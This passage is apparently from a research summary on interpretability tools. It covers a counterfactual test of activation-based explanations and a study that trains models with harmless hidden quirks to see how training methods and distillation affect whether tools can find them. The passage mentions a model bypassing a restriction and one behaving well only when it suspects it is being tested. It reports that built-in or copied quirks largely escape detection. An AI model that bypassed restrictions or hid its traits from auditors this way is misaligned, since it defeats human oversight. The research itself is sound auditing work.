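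They add that claims about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction. Saying that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on activations as no more than "suggestive evidence" until tools do better on tests like CHIVE.

The paper also leaves open whether activations lack the causal information or whether current tools fail to extract it. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls the test fair but says it is not where he most expected such tools to help. He is more hopeful about cases where editing the prompt is impractical,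 such as checking whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

### When the training method decides how well a tool works

The same kinds of tools had succeeded in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked investigators to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training makes the quirk unusually easy to spot, because it leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt.

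In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Six of their seven methods add the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that embed the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh builds the quirk into the model's original training on preferred answers, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

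A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They then applied four tools: activation oracles, two methods that translate internal vectors into words, and steering, which exaggerates the difference between the trained model's activations and those of the original model.

The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Quirks built into a model's original training were nearly always among the hardest to find with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other training methods varied by quirk, and sometimes between the two base models. Earlier work had found that adding unrelated data hides quirks. Here, it made them harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four.

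Copying a quirk into another model made it much harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the quirky models' responses, again matching how often the quirk appeared. Investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the copies.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only with the cake quirk, which the tools seldom found in any model. The result is therefore weak evidence that chance matters less than the training method. The experiments measured whether a tool could identify a known quirk, not whether it could forecast new behaviour, and they did not test attention weights.

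Even so, a comparison between tools can depend heavily on which models the researchers use. Suppose tool A finds 60% of quirks added after training but only 10% of those built in, while tool B finds 50% and 30%. If nine in ten test models had their quirks added after training, A would find 55% of quirks overall and B would find 48%. If nine in ten had them built in, A would find 15% and B would find 32%.

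Researchers should therefore compare tools on the same models, include several training methods and report results for each method separately. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend matching models on how strongly they show the behaviour, and including copied models as hard cases. The equivalent for attention patterns would be to report, separately for each training configuration, how much they improve on the predictions of an observer who sees only the transcript.

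The training configuration also affects how much one can conclude when a tool finds nothing. If a tool detects 60% of quirks in one kind of model and 10% in another, finding none is moderately reassuring for the first kind but almost meaningless for the second.
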